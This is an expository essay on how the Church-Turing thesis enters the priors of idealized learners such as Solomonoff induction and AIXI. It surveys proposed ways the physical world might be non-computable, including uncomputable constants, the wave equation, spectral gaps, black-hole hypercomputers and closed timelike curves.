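# The Church-Turing thesis in the priors of artificial agents, and what follows if the world is not computable

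## What is the Church-Turing thesis, and how does it enter an agent's prior?

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by a step-by-step mechanical method. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. The logician Alonzo Church made an equivalent claim the same year. The thesis plays a part in the theory of ideal reasoning, which asks what a perfect learner would believe before seeing any evidence. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that such a learner should consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and should give more credence to shorter programs. Marcus Hutter later added actions and rewards to this scheme and called the resulting ideal agent AIXI.

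A learner's *prior* is the set of beliefs it holds before seeing any evidence. Solomonoff's prior covers only worlds that a Turing machine could simulate, and Solomonoff proved that in any such world, the predictions of a learner using this prior converge on the right probabilities. If nature contains something that no Turing machine can simulate, the learner's hypotheses don't include the true world. Some researchers consider this omission harmless because only the learner's reasoning has to be computable. Others consider it a real gap because the learner could never come to believe in such a world, whatever it observed.

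### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that each hold one symbol from a finite set. A head reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules specifies either that the machine halts or which symbol the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

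Some Turing machines are *universal*, meaning that they can reproduce the output of any other Turing machine when given a coded description of that machine along with its input. An ordinary computer would be a universal Turing machine if it never ran out of memory, so "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable from here on. A function, a number or a sequence is *computable* if some program can work it out given unlimited time and memory.

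No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose there were such a program, H, which takes the text of any program and an input for it, and always correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to build a second program, D. D takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text, and does the opposite. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D whichever answer it gives, and a program that is always correct cannot exist.

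Half of the halting problem is easy, though, because running a program that halts will eventually show that it does. One can keep a guess that starts at "runs forever" and switches to "halts" if the program stops. This guess changes at most once and always ends up right, but until it changes, nobody watching can know whether it will. Mathematicians call an answer *limit-computable* when a program's guesses eventually settle on it in this way, without any signal that they have settled. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that would correctly determine whether any given program halts. It is the standard example of a *hypercomputer*, meaning any physical device that computes something no Turing machine can.

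The busy beaver function, BB(n), is a well-known uncomputable function. It gives the longest finite running time of any n-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape. For machines with two symbols, the first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Each value is a definite whole number. But if a program could calculate some function f that was at least BB(n) for every n, it could settle any halting question by running the n-state machine for f(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop. No program can settle every halting question, so no such f exists, and BB(n) outgrows every function that a program can calculate.

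Chaitin's constant, usually written Ω, takes its name from Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the mathematics of program length. Feed a universal machine a program chosen by coin flips, one flip per bit, under a coding in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Ω is the probability that the machine halts:

$$\Omega = \sum_{p\ \text{halts}} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The first n binary digits of Ω would be enough to determine whether each program of up to n bits halts. One could run all programs in parallel, add $2^{-\text{length}(p)}$ to a total each time a program p halts, and wait until the total reaches the number given by those n digits. Any program of n bits or fewer still running at that point will never halt, because halting would add at least $2^{-n}$ and bring the total above Ω. So Ω is a definite number between 0 and 1 whose digits no program can generate.

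### One name, two theses

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did arithmetic by rote with pencil and paper, and the original thesis is about what such a person could do. The thesis, as Copeland and Shagrir (2019) state it in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that a Turing machine can compute every function that an idealized human computer can.

The evidence for that claim is strong. Decades of attempts to find a counterexample have failed. In 1936 four independent definitions of "calculable" turned out to pick out the same functions. Turing also argued directly that a Turing machine can copy every step of a person's calculation. A person calculating can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, changes one symbol at a time, looks next at a square close to one just seen, and has only finitely many distinguishable states of mind. Turing did not regard this as a mathematical proof,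 since its premises about people rest on intuition. Copeland and Shagrir agree, but hold that the arguments are enough to establish the thesis.

The *physical Church-Turing thesis* is a separate thesis about nature, which Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch independently proposed in 1985. In Copeland and Shagrir's formulation, it is the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. This is a much stronger claim than the original thesis, because it also covers systems such as stars and waterfalls, which are not carrying out a method. Turing's argument for the original thesis does not support the physical one. The logician Robin Gandy pointed out that crucial steps in that argument depend on the calculator being human, and that they fail even for a parallel machine, which might print any number of symbols at once.

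The physical thesis comes in several strengths. Copeland and Shagrir, following Gualtiero Piccinini, call a version "modest" if it covers only physical systems that compute, and "bold" if it covers every physical process. They add a "super-bold" version, on which a Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of every system's behaviour, including answers to questions about its unlimited future. This is stronger than the bold version because a world could be simulable moment by moment while some questions about it had no computable answer. For example, each step of a Turing machine is easy to simulate, but no program can determine in general whether a machine will ever halt. The bold version is the one that matters for an agent whose task is to predict its next observation. Copeland and Shagrir think it is unknown, at the present stage of physics, whether any of the three is true.

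### Building the prior

The scheme into which Solomonoff fitted programs is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that everything an agent observes arrives as a string of bits. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$, each of which gives a probability to every possible string, and it attaches to each a positive weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to no more than one. Its overall probability for a string x is the weighted sum

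$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

When a new bit comes in, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that bit, then rescales the weights. This shifts weight from hypotheses that predicted badly to those that predicted well. Bayes's rule does not determine which hypotheses should be on the list or what their starting weights should be.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents Solomonoff's list of hypotheses as containing all the *computable measures*. A computable measure is a probability distribution over data sequences whose values a program can calculate to any precision. The hypotheses can therefore be random processes, as long as their odds are computable. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017) gives the example of a fair coin tossed forever. The process is computable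 because its odds have a one-line description, but almost surely no program could print the resulting sequence of heads and tails.

For the weights Solomonoff turned to simplicity, in a sense now named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal machine U:

$$K(x) = \min_p\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

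Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. One line of code can print the 9s, but a program that prints the random number has to contain it in full. No program can calculate K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for x, one would have to know whether any shorter program that is still running will eventually print x, which is the halting problem again.

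K also depends on the choice of U. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large, and for any string there is some contrived machine on which its complexity is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as a philosophical nuisance. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg takes the problem more seriously, noting in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that many people consider the arbitrary choice of machine a main challenge for the theory.

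Each hypothesis ν then gets the starting weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν, so each extra bit halves the weight.

There is a second route to the same place, and it begins with no preference for simplicity at all. Take every program of exactly ℓ bits, for some large ℓ, and weight them all equally, at $2^{-\ell}$ each. A program that does all its work in its first k bits can have anything whatever in the remaining ℓ − k, so it occurs $2^{\ell-k}$ times in the list, and its copies together weigh $2^{-k}$. Shorter programs end up with more weight simply because there are more ways of padding them. Let ℓ grow without limit, count each program once without its padding, and the result is the *Solomonoff prior*:

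$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

U(p) = x* means that the output of p begins with x. M(x) is also the probability that the universal machine, fed an endless stream of coin flips as its program, prints output that begins with x. Rathmanner and Hutter report that this sum over deterministic programs agrees, up to a constant factor, with the weighted sum over probabilistic hypotheses. This is roughly because a random process amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones, each with its own list of outcomes fixed in advance.

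### A worked example, and the missing probability

A toy machine with only four programs shows the arithmetic.

| Program | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1111… |
| 10 | 1/4 | 101010… |
| 110 | 1/8 | 110110… |
| 111 | 1/8 | 11, then nothing more, though the machine keeps running |

The agent sees a 1. All four programs begin with 1, so its beliefs stay the same. It then sees a second 1, which rules out the alternating program. The weights of the remaining three add up to M(11) = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/4. Dividing each weight by that total gives the all-ones program 2/3 of the agent's belief and the other two programs 1/6 each.

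For the third bit, the probability of a 1 is M(111)/M(11) = 2/3, and the probability of a 0 is M(110)/M(11) = 1/6. These add up to only 5/6 because the remaining 1/6 belongs to the program that has stopped producing output. If the third bit is 0, only the program that repeats 110 remains, and the agent becomes certain of every later bit. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs would still fit the observed bits, so the agent would not become certain so quickly.

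M satisfies M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x) for every string x, so it is called a *semimeasure*. A probability distribution over infinite strings would require the two sides to be equal. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) treats M as a normal probability distribution by counting finite strings as well as infinite ones as possible outcomes. The difference M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1) is then the probability that the data end after x.

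The silent programs can't simply be thrown out, because no general method can identify them, for much the same reason that no program solves the halting problem. A deeper obstacle is that no measure is universal among the computable measures. Leonid Levin noted this in his 1971 dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information* (English translation 2010), which put the theory on a rigorous footing. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of the underlying argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that calculates the probabilities the predictor assigns to 0 and 1 at each step, then prints a bit to which it assigned one half or less. The program's output is computable, but the predictor never learns it, however many bits it is given. The argument against H used the same construction.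 Any predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable.

M is only mildly uncomputable, since a program can approximate M(x) from below. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer and adds up the weights of those whose output begins with x, so the total never decreases. Functions that can be approximated this way are called *lower semicomputable*. M is a universal member of the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures: for every other member ν there is a constant c > 0 such that M(x) ≥ c·ν(x) for all strings x. This property is called dominance, and the prior's guarantees follow from it.

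Solomonoff also described a way to rescale M so that the probabilities add up to one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, observe that the rescaled version keeps M's dominance. However, it is further from computable than M, since it is only limit-computable. M's next-bit predictions are also only limit-computable, so an agent that made them exactly would be a hypercomputer, even though its hypotheses exclude hypercomputers.

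### Adding actions: AIXI

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe how AIXI extends prediction to an agent whose actions may change what it observes. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Each hypothesis is a program that takes actions as input and outputs percepts, and the prior gives the probability of a string of percepts conditional on the actions the agent has taken. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history. AIXI calculates the expected total reward of each policy, usually counting later rewards for less, by averaging over all the programs in proportion to their weights. It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward. Rathmanner and Hutter call AIXI the most intelligent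 agent possible, under a definition of intelligence that Hutter devised with Shane Legg. AIXI is uncomputable because its prior is, and everything in this section about what the prior includes and excludes also applies to AIXI.

### Where the thesis comes in

For the predictive half of the scheme, Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* requires only that the true environment be computable. The Church-Turing thesis makes this requirement look mild. Rathmanner and Hutter write that, according to the thesis, the computable measures include "essentially any conceivable natural environment".

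They argue, roughly, that every model scientists use consists of precise rules, which a programmer can turn into an algorithm. On their account, the laws that govern particle interactions are calculable, so the behaviour of larger systems built from particles is calculable too. They add that quantum mechanics appears to involve true randomness, but a Turing machine with access to a source of random bits can reproduce that. They also cite John von Neumann's boast that if anyone told him precisely what a machine cannot do, he could build a machine to do it.

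Two claims are mixed together here. The first is that a program can express any hypothesis precise enough for a person to calculate with. The original thesis supports this claim, and Rathmanner and Hutter state that version of it, in terms of a human following a fixed procedure. The second claim is that the actual world behaves like one of those hypotheses. This requires the physical thesis, which arguments about pencil-and-paper calculation do not establish. Rathmanner and Hutter do offer evidence that any physical system we know of is computable, but this is an empirical generalization, independent of what Turing showed.

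A precisely stated task can still be uncomputable. For example, no program can solve the halting problem or print the digits of Ω. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that von Neumann's remark is not quite mathematically correct and that infinities cause trouble. They expect the trouble to stay within pure mathematics because they take the physical universe to be fundamentally finite, which is also a claim about physics.

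Other authors are more explicit about which thesis they need. *Law without law* (2017) notes that the original thesis does not directly concern physics, and bases the use of Solomonoff's method in our world on the physical version, which it describes as supported by experience and various arguments. Sterkenburg calls the restriction to computable processes an inductive assumption like any other. He writes that treating it as universal means committing to something like the physical thesis, a stance he finds hard to evaluate. Copeland and Shagrir warn computer scientists against taking the physical versions for established fact just because they share the name of a thesis almost everyone accepts.

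Sterkenburg's description seems the right one. The agent's designer assumes that the true world is somewhere on the agent's list, an assumption that statisticians call *realizability*, and the physical thesis is the reason for thinking it holds. (A separate defence needs only the original thesis: by dominance, M does nearly as well as any computable rival on any data at all.)

### What gets probability zero

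M gives every finite string of bits a positive probability, because some program prints it, even if that program simply contains the whole string. M(x) is at least $2^{-Km(x)}$, where Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. This holds for the first thousand digits of Ω as well as for a thousand 9s. In the toy example, the observations 1100 would have ruled out every program and made the agent divide by zero, which cannot happen with the full prior.

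If some program of k bits prints an infinite sequence ω, then M gives every opening stretch of ω a probability of at least $2^{-k}$. If no program prints ω, each opening stretch still has positive probability, but these probabilities approach zero as the stretches get longer, so ω as a whole has probability zero. According to a proposition in *Randomness and Semi-measures* (2013), an infinite sequence is computable if and only if some lower semicomputable semimeasure gives the whole sequence positive probability.

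To see why the harder half of that result holds, suppose a machine fed coin flips had a positive chance of printing exactly ω. Then after some finite opening run of flips, that chance would be above one half. A program could store that run, try all the ways the flips might continue, and print each next bit of ω once continuations with a combined probability above one half agreed on it. That program would print ω, so ω would be computable.

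Assigning probability zero to a particular infinite sequence is often harmless. An agent that believes a coin is fair does this for every infinite sequence of heads and tails. The zero matters when the sequence follows a definite but uncomputable rule. Anyone can state the hypothesis "The next bits will be the digits of Ω" in a line, and a hypercomputer could make it true, but no program on the agent's list corresponds to it.

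Rathmanner and Hutter note that adding all the non-computable environments to the list would not change any prediction, because the universal prior gives each of them zero. (Strictly, their list already includes M, which is lower semicomputable but not computable, so the boundary lies slightly beyond the computable.) They mean this as reassurance that the list omits nothing that would count, but it also shows how complete the exclusion is. Bayes's rule updates a hypothesis's weight by multiplication, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there however many successful predictions it makes. If AIXI were given a box that answered halting questions, it would assign positive probability to every finite run of correct answers, but always zero to the hypothesis that the box is a halting oracle.

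## Could the physical world be non-computable?

An agent that gives probability zero to halting oracles is mistaken only if the world could contain one, or something else that no program can simulate. The physical Church-Turing thesis could fail in four ways. Nature might produce random outcomes. Its constants or starting conditions might be numbers that no program can generate. Its laws might raise questions that no program can answer. Or someone might be able to build a hypercomputer. Most mathematical results about these possibilities concern idealized models. *The Church-Turing Thesis* found "not a shred of evidence" that the strongest version of the physical thesis is false in the actual universe, but considered it premature to call that version true.

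### Random outcomes

An endless run of fair coin tosses almost surely matches no program's output. Programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the tosses have probability zero of matching any given program's output, and countably many zeros add up to zero. If quantum measurements are truly random and can go on forever, nature routinely produces non-computable sequences.

In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir accept that unlimited genuine randomness would refute the bold thesis, which says that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system. They regard it as an open question whether nature contains a source of such randomness. But the refutation depends on requiring a deterministic machine to reproduce the actual outcomes. Rathmanner and Hutter's Turing machine with a source of random bits would match the probabilities of those outcomes, which is all that a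 simulation of a random process can be expected to do.

No one could use randomness as an oracle either. By the earlier argument about the sequence ω, a random source has no chance of producing a useful uncomputable sequence chosen in advance, such as the digits of Ω. Quantum computers don't change this. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) notes that deterministic, randomized and quantum Turing machines can all solve the same problems, though not equally fast.

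Solomonoff's prior does require the probabilities themselves to be computable. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, argues that physics guarantees this. The wave function of a finite quantum system has finitely many parameters, which determine the probability of every measurement result. The Bekenstein bound also limits the entropy of any system of finite size and energy. Özkural concludes that Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to every physical prediction problem.

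That conclusion is too strong, because a finite list of parameters can include non-computable numbers. A coin that lands heads with probability Ω has one parameter and an entropy of at most one bit per toss, yet no program can compute that probability to arbitrary precision.

### Non-computable constants

Almost all real numbers are non-computable, for the same reason that almost all sequences are. If a particle's starting position could be any real number in some range, almost surely no program could generate its digits. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini concluded that most physical processes in a continuous world are uncomputable, since a Turing machine can take only as many inputs as there are whole numbers.

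Copeland and Shagrir reply that the bold thesis requires only simulation to any specified accuracy. A function on the real numbers counts as computable in this sense if, for any accuracy required of the answer, a program can work out how accurate the inputs must be and then produce the answer from inputs that accurate. Addition is computable by this definition even when the numbers added are not. To find x + y to within one thousandth, a program needs x and y only to within one two-thousandth each. Copeland and Shagrir report that the known laws of physics mostly meet this definition.

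This makes the laws computable, but a simulation still needs a source for the digits of its inputs. A programmer could write enough digits of a constant into a program to reach any given accuracy, but if the constant is non-computable, no single program will work for every accuracy. Some systems reveal more of these digits over time. Suppose a quantity x between 0 and 1 doubles every second and drops its whole-number part, and an observer sees only whether x is below one half. The observer's record is the binary expansion of the starting value. If x started at Ω, this simple law would produce a non-computable record.

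The physicist Cristopher Moore described a more physical example, in which a particle bounces between flat and curved mirrors inside a square. Copeland and Shagrir quote the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky's calculation that predicting the particle's position to within one half after k rounds requires knowing its starting position to within $2^{-(k+1)}$.

If a measurable constant were equal to the non-computable number Ω, its digits could be used to determine whether programs halt. A forum post, *Can somebody explain this to me?*, calls such a measurement physically implausible even if a suitable quantity existed. Pitowsky points out that physicists never measure more than a few decimal digits. Özkural adds that the uncertainty principle limits the precision of every physical quantity, and that a random real number contains infinite information, more than the Bekenstein bound allows. The Bekenstein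 argument works better against non-computable starting conditions than against constants, because the bound limits what a region of space can store. A constant such as the strength of gravity is part of the laws and isn't stored in any region.

Even measuring a physical constant with unlimited precision would probably not help answer halting questions. If its digits were chosen at random, the constant would almost surely be non-computable, but its digits would no more contain the answers than coin flips would.

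### A wave that reaches the height Ω

One might expect a simple law to turn computable starting conditions into computable results. Richards and Pour-El (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*, showed that this can fail for the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation, an idealized description of sound, light and other waves:

$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial t^2} = \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}+\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial y^2}+\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial z^2}$$

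Here u is the height of the wave at each place and time. For some starting shapes that a program can calculate to any accuracy, no program can calculate the later wave. According to a theorem in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022), there is a computable starting shape for which the height at the origin at time 2π is a non-computable number, although both the place and the time are computable.

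A simplified construction shows how this can happen. Suppose the wave starts at rest, and its starting height f(r) depends only on the distance r from a central point. With the wave's speed set to 1, everything that starts at distance t reaches the centre together at time t, and the height there is

$$u(0,t) = f(t) + t\,f'(t)$$

where f′ is the slope of the starting shape. The height at the centre therefore depends on a slope, and a program may be able to calculate a shape to any accuracy without being able to calculate its slope.

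To build such a shape, run all programs in parallel and let $\ell_n$ be the length of the nth program to halt. Then add together infinitely many ripples:

$$f(r) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-\ell_n}\, 2^{-n} \sin\!\big(2^n (r-1)\big)$$

(The shape should also fade smoothly to zero near the centre and far away from it.) The nth ripple is never higher than $2^{-n}$. A program can therefore calculate f to within $2^{-N}$ by waiting for N programs to halt and ignoring all later ripples. But the ripples get narrower as fast as they get lower, so at r = 1 the nth ripple still has a slope of $2^{-\ell_n}$. Those slopes add up to

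$$f'(1) = \sum_n 2^{-\ell_n} = \Omega$$

Since f(1) = 0, the height at the centre at time 1 is exactly Ω. (The slope varies too raggedly for f to have a curvature, so u satisfies the wave equation only in the generalized sense that mathematicians call a weak solution.)

The computer scientist Klaus Weihrauch asked whether anyone could turn the original example into a working "wave computer". Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considers three attempts:

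- An experimenter might try to prepare the starting wave exactly. This would require controlling infinitely many properties, and measurements can guarantee only finitely many. In the construction above, if the distance r = 1 stands for one metre, the 119th ripple would have a wavelength shorter than the Planck length, about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres, at which physicists expect ordinary notions of distance to break down.
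- The experimenter might prepare a series of waves whose heights match the desired shape more and more closely. The results need not converge, because two shapes can have nearly the same height everywhere and very different slopes.
- The experimenter might match the slopes as well. The results would then converge on the right answer, but no program can supply the list of slopes to match. In the construction above, one would need to know Ω to set up the experiment that reveals it.

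The result also depends on how one measures the closeness of two waves. Ketland (2000), in *Re: non-computable waves*, explains that Pour-El and Richards compared waves by their greatest difference in height. If one compares them by energy, which takes slopes into account, computable starting conditions always lead to computable waves. According to *Comparing representations for function spaces in computable analysis* (2015), Weihrauch and Ning Zhong later resolved the puzzle by showing that a program can solve the wave equation, given the right function spaces.

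Quantum mechanics seems less prone to non-computability. Weihrauch reports a proof by Zhong that a program can calculate how the quantum state of a single particle evolves. *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics* (Pratt, 2008) cites a 1983 proof by John Baez that the same holds for any number of particles interacting through electric forces.

Pitowsky doubted that such a complicated starting shape would ever arise naturally, but he still concluded from the example that physical processes need not preserve computability. This seems fair. The wave equation gives a mathematical reason not to take the bold thesis for granted, but it gives no practical way to calculate anything new.

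### Undecidable questions about matter

In 2015 the mathematicians Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf published a proof that no program can solve the *spectral gap* problem. The spectral gap of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. Some materials have a gap, while in others the possible energies rise continuously from the lowest, and whether a material has a gap greatly affects how it behaves. The problem is to determine whether a material has a gap, given a description of how its neighbouring atoms interact.

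Cubitt and his co-authors designed interactions for a two-dimensional lattice of atoms so that whether the lattice has a spectral gap depends on whether a given Turing machine halts. Any program that could always determine whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

The proof is about an infinite lattice, but it also implies that a finite lattice can look gapless as it grows and then, at some size, switch to having a gap. No program can calculate that size in general. However many sizes an experimenter tested, the next might behave differently. Cubitt and his co-authors acknowledge that their model is highly artificial. *The Church-Turing Thesis* adds that the problem might become computable if each atom had only a realistically small number of possible states.

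The spectral gap result threatens only the super-bold thesis, which covers questions about a system's unlimited future or unlimited size. For any finite lattice, a program can compute the energies to any accuracy by solving a finite matrix problem. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* describes this kind of non-computability as routine. It arises in any theory that allows someone to construct a Turing machine with unlimited memory. Moore's bouncing particle is another example. Its path can imitate a universal Turing machine, so no program can determine in general whether the particle will ever enter a certain part of the square.

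Copeland and Shagrir cite a 2012 result by Jens Eisert, Markus Müller and Christian Gogolin that no program can always determine whether repeated quantum measurements could ever produce certain sequences of outcomes. The corresponding question for classical measurements is easy to decide. The difficulty again arises because the question sets no limit on the number of measurements, and none of these results gives an experimenter a way to solve the halting problem. Getting an answer from the lattice, for example, would require examining an infinite sample or knowing in advance how large a finite sample to examine, and that size is uncomputable.

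### Does undecidability make the universe non-algorithmic?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, draw a much larger conclusion from undecidability. They treat a final theory of physics as a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences, including the existence of spacetime. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, if such a system is consistent and can express arithmetic, some true statements have no proof within it. Faizal and colleagues hold that these unprovable truths correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.

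They also cite Alfred Tarski's proof that such a system cannot define truth for its own language, and Chaitin's proof of a limit on what it can establish about complexity. They treat the spectral gap and similar results as empirical support. They propose adding a "truth predicate" to the theory, a non-algorithmic standard that marks statements as true, including those that no program could derive. They believe that nature contains something corresponding to this predicate. Since any simulation is an algorithm, they conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation.

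In *Provability vs. Execution*, an independently written reply, Redden (2025) objects that this confuses what a theory can prove with what a process can do. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. The game can imitate any Turing machine, so no program can determine in general whether a pattern will ever settle down. Yet an ordinary computer runs it easily, because calculating the next step never requires the answer to an undecidable question. To show that no computer could simulate the universe, one would have to show that getting from one state of the universe to the next does require such answers.

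Redden's objection seems decisive. The argument of Faizal and colleagues depends on matching Gödel's unprovable statements with black hole states, and they give no reason to accept the match. Gödel's construction yields a statement about all whole numbers, whereas the state of a black hole at a given moment is a single fact that a simulation could reach by running. Faizal and colleagues also misstate Chaitin's theorem, which is that a theory cannot prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above a certain limit. They claim that a theory can't decide any sufficiently complex statement, but a theory can easily prove that a long random number equals itself, and that statement is as complex as the number.

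Redden's reply attributes the lack of any realizable hypercomputer to the Church-Turing thesis. This is circular, because the physical version of that thesis is in dispute. The objection about proof and execution doesn't depend on that claim.

Faizal and colleagues also appeal to an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no program can prove. Penrose suggested that the brain does this by using a non-computable process involved in the collapse of quantum states. If he were right, the brain would be a hypercomputer, and the physical thesis would fail independently of Gödel's theorem. Copeland and Shagrir call Penrose's conjecture highly controversial.

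### Computing with a black hole

The most developed proposal for a hypercomputer relies on general relativity, in which clocks on different paths can measure very different amounts of time between the same two events. In a *Malament-Hogarth spacetime*, a computer could run forever by its own clock while its entire path lies in the past of a single event that an observer reaches in finite time. A message sent at any stage of the computer's run could reach the observer by that event.

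Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, propose using a rotating black hole. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) describes the arrangement. A computer orbits the black hole in a stable circle, while an observer falls in through the outer horizon and on towards a second, inner horizon, avoiding the singularity. To find out whether a program halts, they would proceed as follows:

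1. The observer writes down 0, for "never halts", and sends the program to the computer.
2. The computer runs the program and sends a signal back only if the program stops.
3. If the observer receives the signal, the observer changes the 0 to a 1.
4. By a fixed time on the observer's clock, the computer's entire future is in the observer's past, and whatever the observer has written down is correct.

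The first three steps are the familiar procedure for keeping a guess that changes at most once. The black hole adds a known time after which no more signals can arrive, so the observer learns when the guess is final.

Philosophers disagree about whether this arrangement would count as *computing* the answer, since it doesn't execute an algorithm in the classical sense. Their disagreement makes no difference to an agent trying to predict what the observer will write down.

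The physical objections are more serious. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton pointed out that signals from the computer's endless future would reach the observer compressed into a short time, with their frequency and energy greatly increased. A single signal could destroy the observer. Etesi and Németi, and others after them, have proposed ways to avoid this. The computer would also need unlimited memory, because a program may use any amount of space before it halts. Pitowsky raised this problem, and Scott Aaronson has argued that so much matter and energy would conflict with basic principles of quantum gravity. Németi and Gyula Dávid have proposed a solution. The scheme also needs a black hole that lasts forever, but quantum theory predicts that black holes slowly evaporate.

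It's also uncertain whether real black holes have the required interior. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) notes that Malament-Hogarth spacetimes are not *globally hyperbolic*, which means that the state of the whole universe at one time doesn't determine everything that happens in them. Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture holds, roughly, that all physically reasonable spacetimes are globally hyperbolic, so a strict version would rule out the scheme. Conversely, according to *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012), all the spacetimes it considers that are not globally hyperbolic are Malament-Hogarth spacetimes in a generalized sense.

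Etesi and Németi distinguish what an idealized device could compute according to a particular physical theory from what a device could compute given everything known about our universe. Their argument concerns an idealized device under classical general relativity, and they acknowledge that a more general theory might overturn the result. The mathematics therefore supports the conditional claim that if classical general relativity were the whole truth and engineers faced no limits on materials, the physical thesis would be false.

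### Computing with time travel

General relativity also has solutions that contain *closed timelike curves*, paths through spacetime that lead back to their own past. A computer on such a path could receive its own output as its input. Using Deutsch's 1991 model of time travel, Aaronson and colleagues worked out exactly which problems such a computer could solve.

Deutsch's model resolves paradoxes with probabilities. Suppose a traveller goes back and kills her grandfather if and only if she was born. Neither "born" nor "not born" is consistent, but a probability of 1/2 is. If she is born with probability 1/2, she kills her grandfather with probability 1/2, and so she is born with probability 1/2. In general, Deutsch assumed that events always follow a *fixed point*, a probability distribution that one trip around the loop leaves unchanged.

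To determine whether a program P halts, Aaronson and colleagues send around the loop a string that is supposed to record the first steps of P's run. On each trip the computer applies these rules:

- If the string is a correct record that ends with P halting, the computer leaves it unchanged and answers "halts".
- If the string is a correct record in which P has not yet halted, the computer tosses a coin. On heads it adds the next step, and on tails it goes back to the blank starting record. It answers "runs forever".
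- If the string is not a correct record, the computer replaces it with the starting record and answers "runs forever".

If P halts, any string would eventually become the complete halting record and stay there, so the only fixed point gives that record probability 1. If P never halts, half of all the probability returns to the starting record on each trip, and each longer record receives half the probability of the one before it. The fixed point therefore gives probability 1/2 to the starting record, 1/4 to the record with one step, 1/8 to the record with two, and so on. In both cases, a single use of the loop gives the right answer with certainty.

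Aaronson and colleagues also proved that a computer of this kind, whether classical or quantum, can solve no more problems than a program with a halting oracle could, so the two can solve exactly the same problems. These are the limit-computable problems, so a computer with a closed timelike curve could calculate the predictions of Solomonoff's prior to any precision, although the prior excludes a world where such a computer exists.

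The construction needs a loop that can carry strings of any length, because no program can calculate how long a halting record may be. If the loop's size is bounded, the computer becomes very fast but can solve only computable problems. The construction also needs Deutsch's assumption about fixed points. In a rival model by Seth Lloyd and colleagues, the only histories that occur are those in which the loop's contents return to their starting state. Computers in that model can solve only computable problems, unless they can also discard all histories in which a calculation runs forever.

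Physicists don't know whether closed timelike curves can exist. Creating one seems to require exotic conditions such as regions of negative energy density, and a definite answer would need a quantum theory of gravity. Even if the curves exist, the fixed point that occurs might be one in which the computer never switches on. Charles Bennett and colleagues also object that Deutsch's model breaks the usual rule for interpreting mixtures of quantum states. Aaronson and colleagues reply that almost any model of time travel will have this problem. They are also happy for readers to take the result as another reason to doubt that such curves exist.

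### What a computable prior covers

Solomonoff's prior covers quantum randomness as long as the probabilities are computable. It also covers worlds whose laws raise undecidable questions, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities of the next observation. For example, an agent could correctly predict every measurement on a growing lattice of atoms, yet never be able to say at what size a gap will appear.

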